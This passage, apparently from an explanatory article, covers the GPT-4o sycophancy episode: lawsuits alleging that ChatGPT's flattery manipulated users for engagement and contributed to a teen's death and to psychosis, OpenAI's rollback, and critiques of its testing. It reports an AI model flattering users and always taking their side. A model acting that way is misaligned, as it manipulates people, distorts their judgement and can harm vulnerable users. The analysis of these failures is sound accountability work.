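In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents many of the plaintiffs, announced more suits. They concern the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib and psychosis that two adults say ChatGPT caused. The group expects these suits to join the coordinated proceedings, which it says concern GPT-4o's design and deployment.

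Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October, and Florida had sued in June, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI made false claims about safety. They cite the sycophancy of some of its models as evidence that it manipulated users to increase engagement. These suits cover much more than one version of GPT-4o, including children's data and autonomous agents.

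OpenAI is contesting claims that it should be held liable for what users do. In a Florida case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

The plaintiffs in the California cases will have to show more than ChatGPT's sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues found that one conversation can change how people judge a dispute, but they did not study suicide or psychosis. Whether the chatbot contributed to a particular death depends on that person's conversations, health and circumstances.

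### Whether quick withdrawal is enough

OpenAI argued in its second account that "our evals won't catch everything" and that real use helps reveal subtle problems. This is reasonable, since no list of tests can cover everything people might ask a chatbot. OpenAI also acted quickly. Within about two days of the full release, it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and it then restored the old version. Few makers of the medical products described earlier could replace every copy in 24 hours.

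But even a short release can affect many people. OpenAI said 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, though it did not say how many had used the update. Restoring the old model also couldn't undo a decision someone had already made on the updated model's advice.

Withdrawing the update worked because the flattery was obvious and appeared suddenly, so users could compare the chatbot with the version they had used a few days earlier. A gradual increase in flattery would be harder to notice, as would a chatbot that never praises users but always takes their side. A person who stops speaking to a relative after such a conversation may give it a thumbs-up, but the relative cannot rate it.

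The limits of testing are also a weak excuse for missing a harm that OpenAI had already identified. It could easily have run a basic check, for example by giving the old and new models the same forum posts and comparing how often each sided with a poster whom readers had judged to be in the wrong. OpenAI would still have had to decide how large an increase was acceptable, and a model trained to pass the check might become needlessly critical. But a sharp rise would have given the uneasy testers a measurement to weigh against the A/B results.

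OpenAI withdrew the update within a few days, but took much longer to respond to distress and dependence. It already had researchers working on emotional reliance in April 2025, but took six months to announce that its standard safety tests would include emotional reliance.
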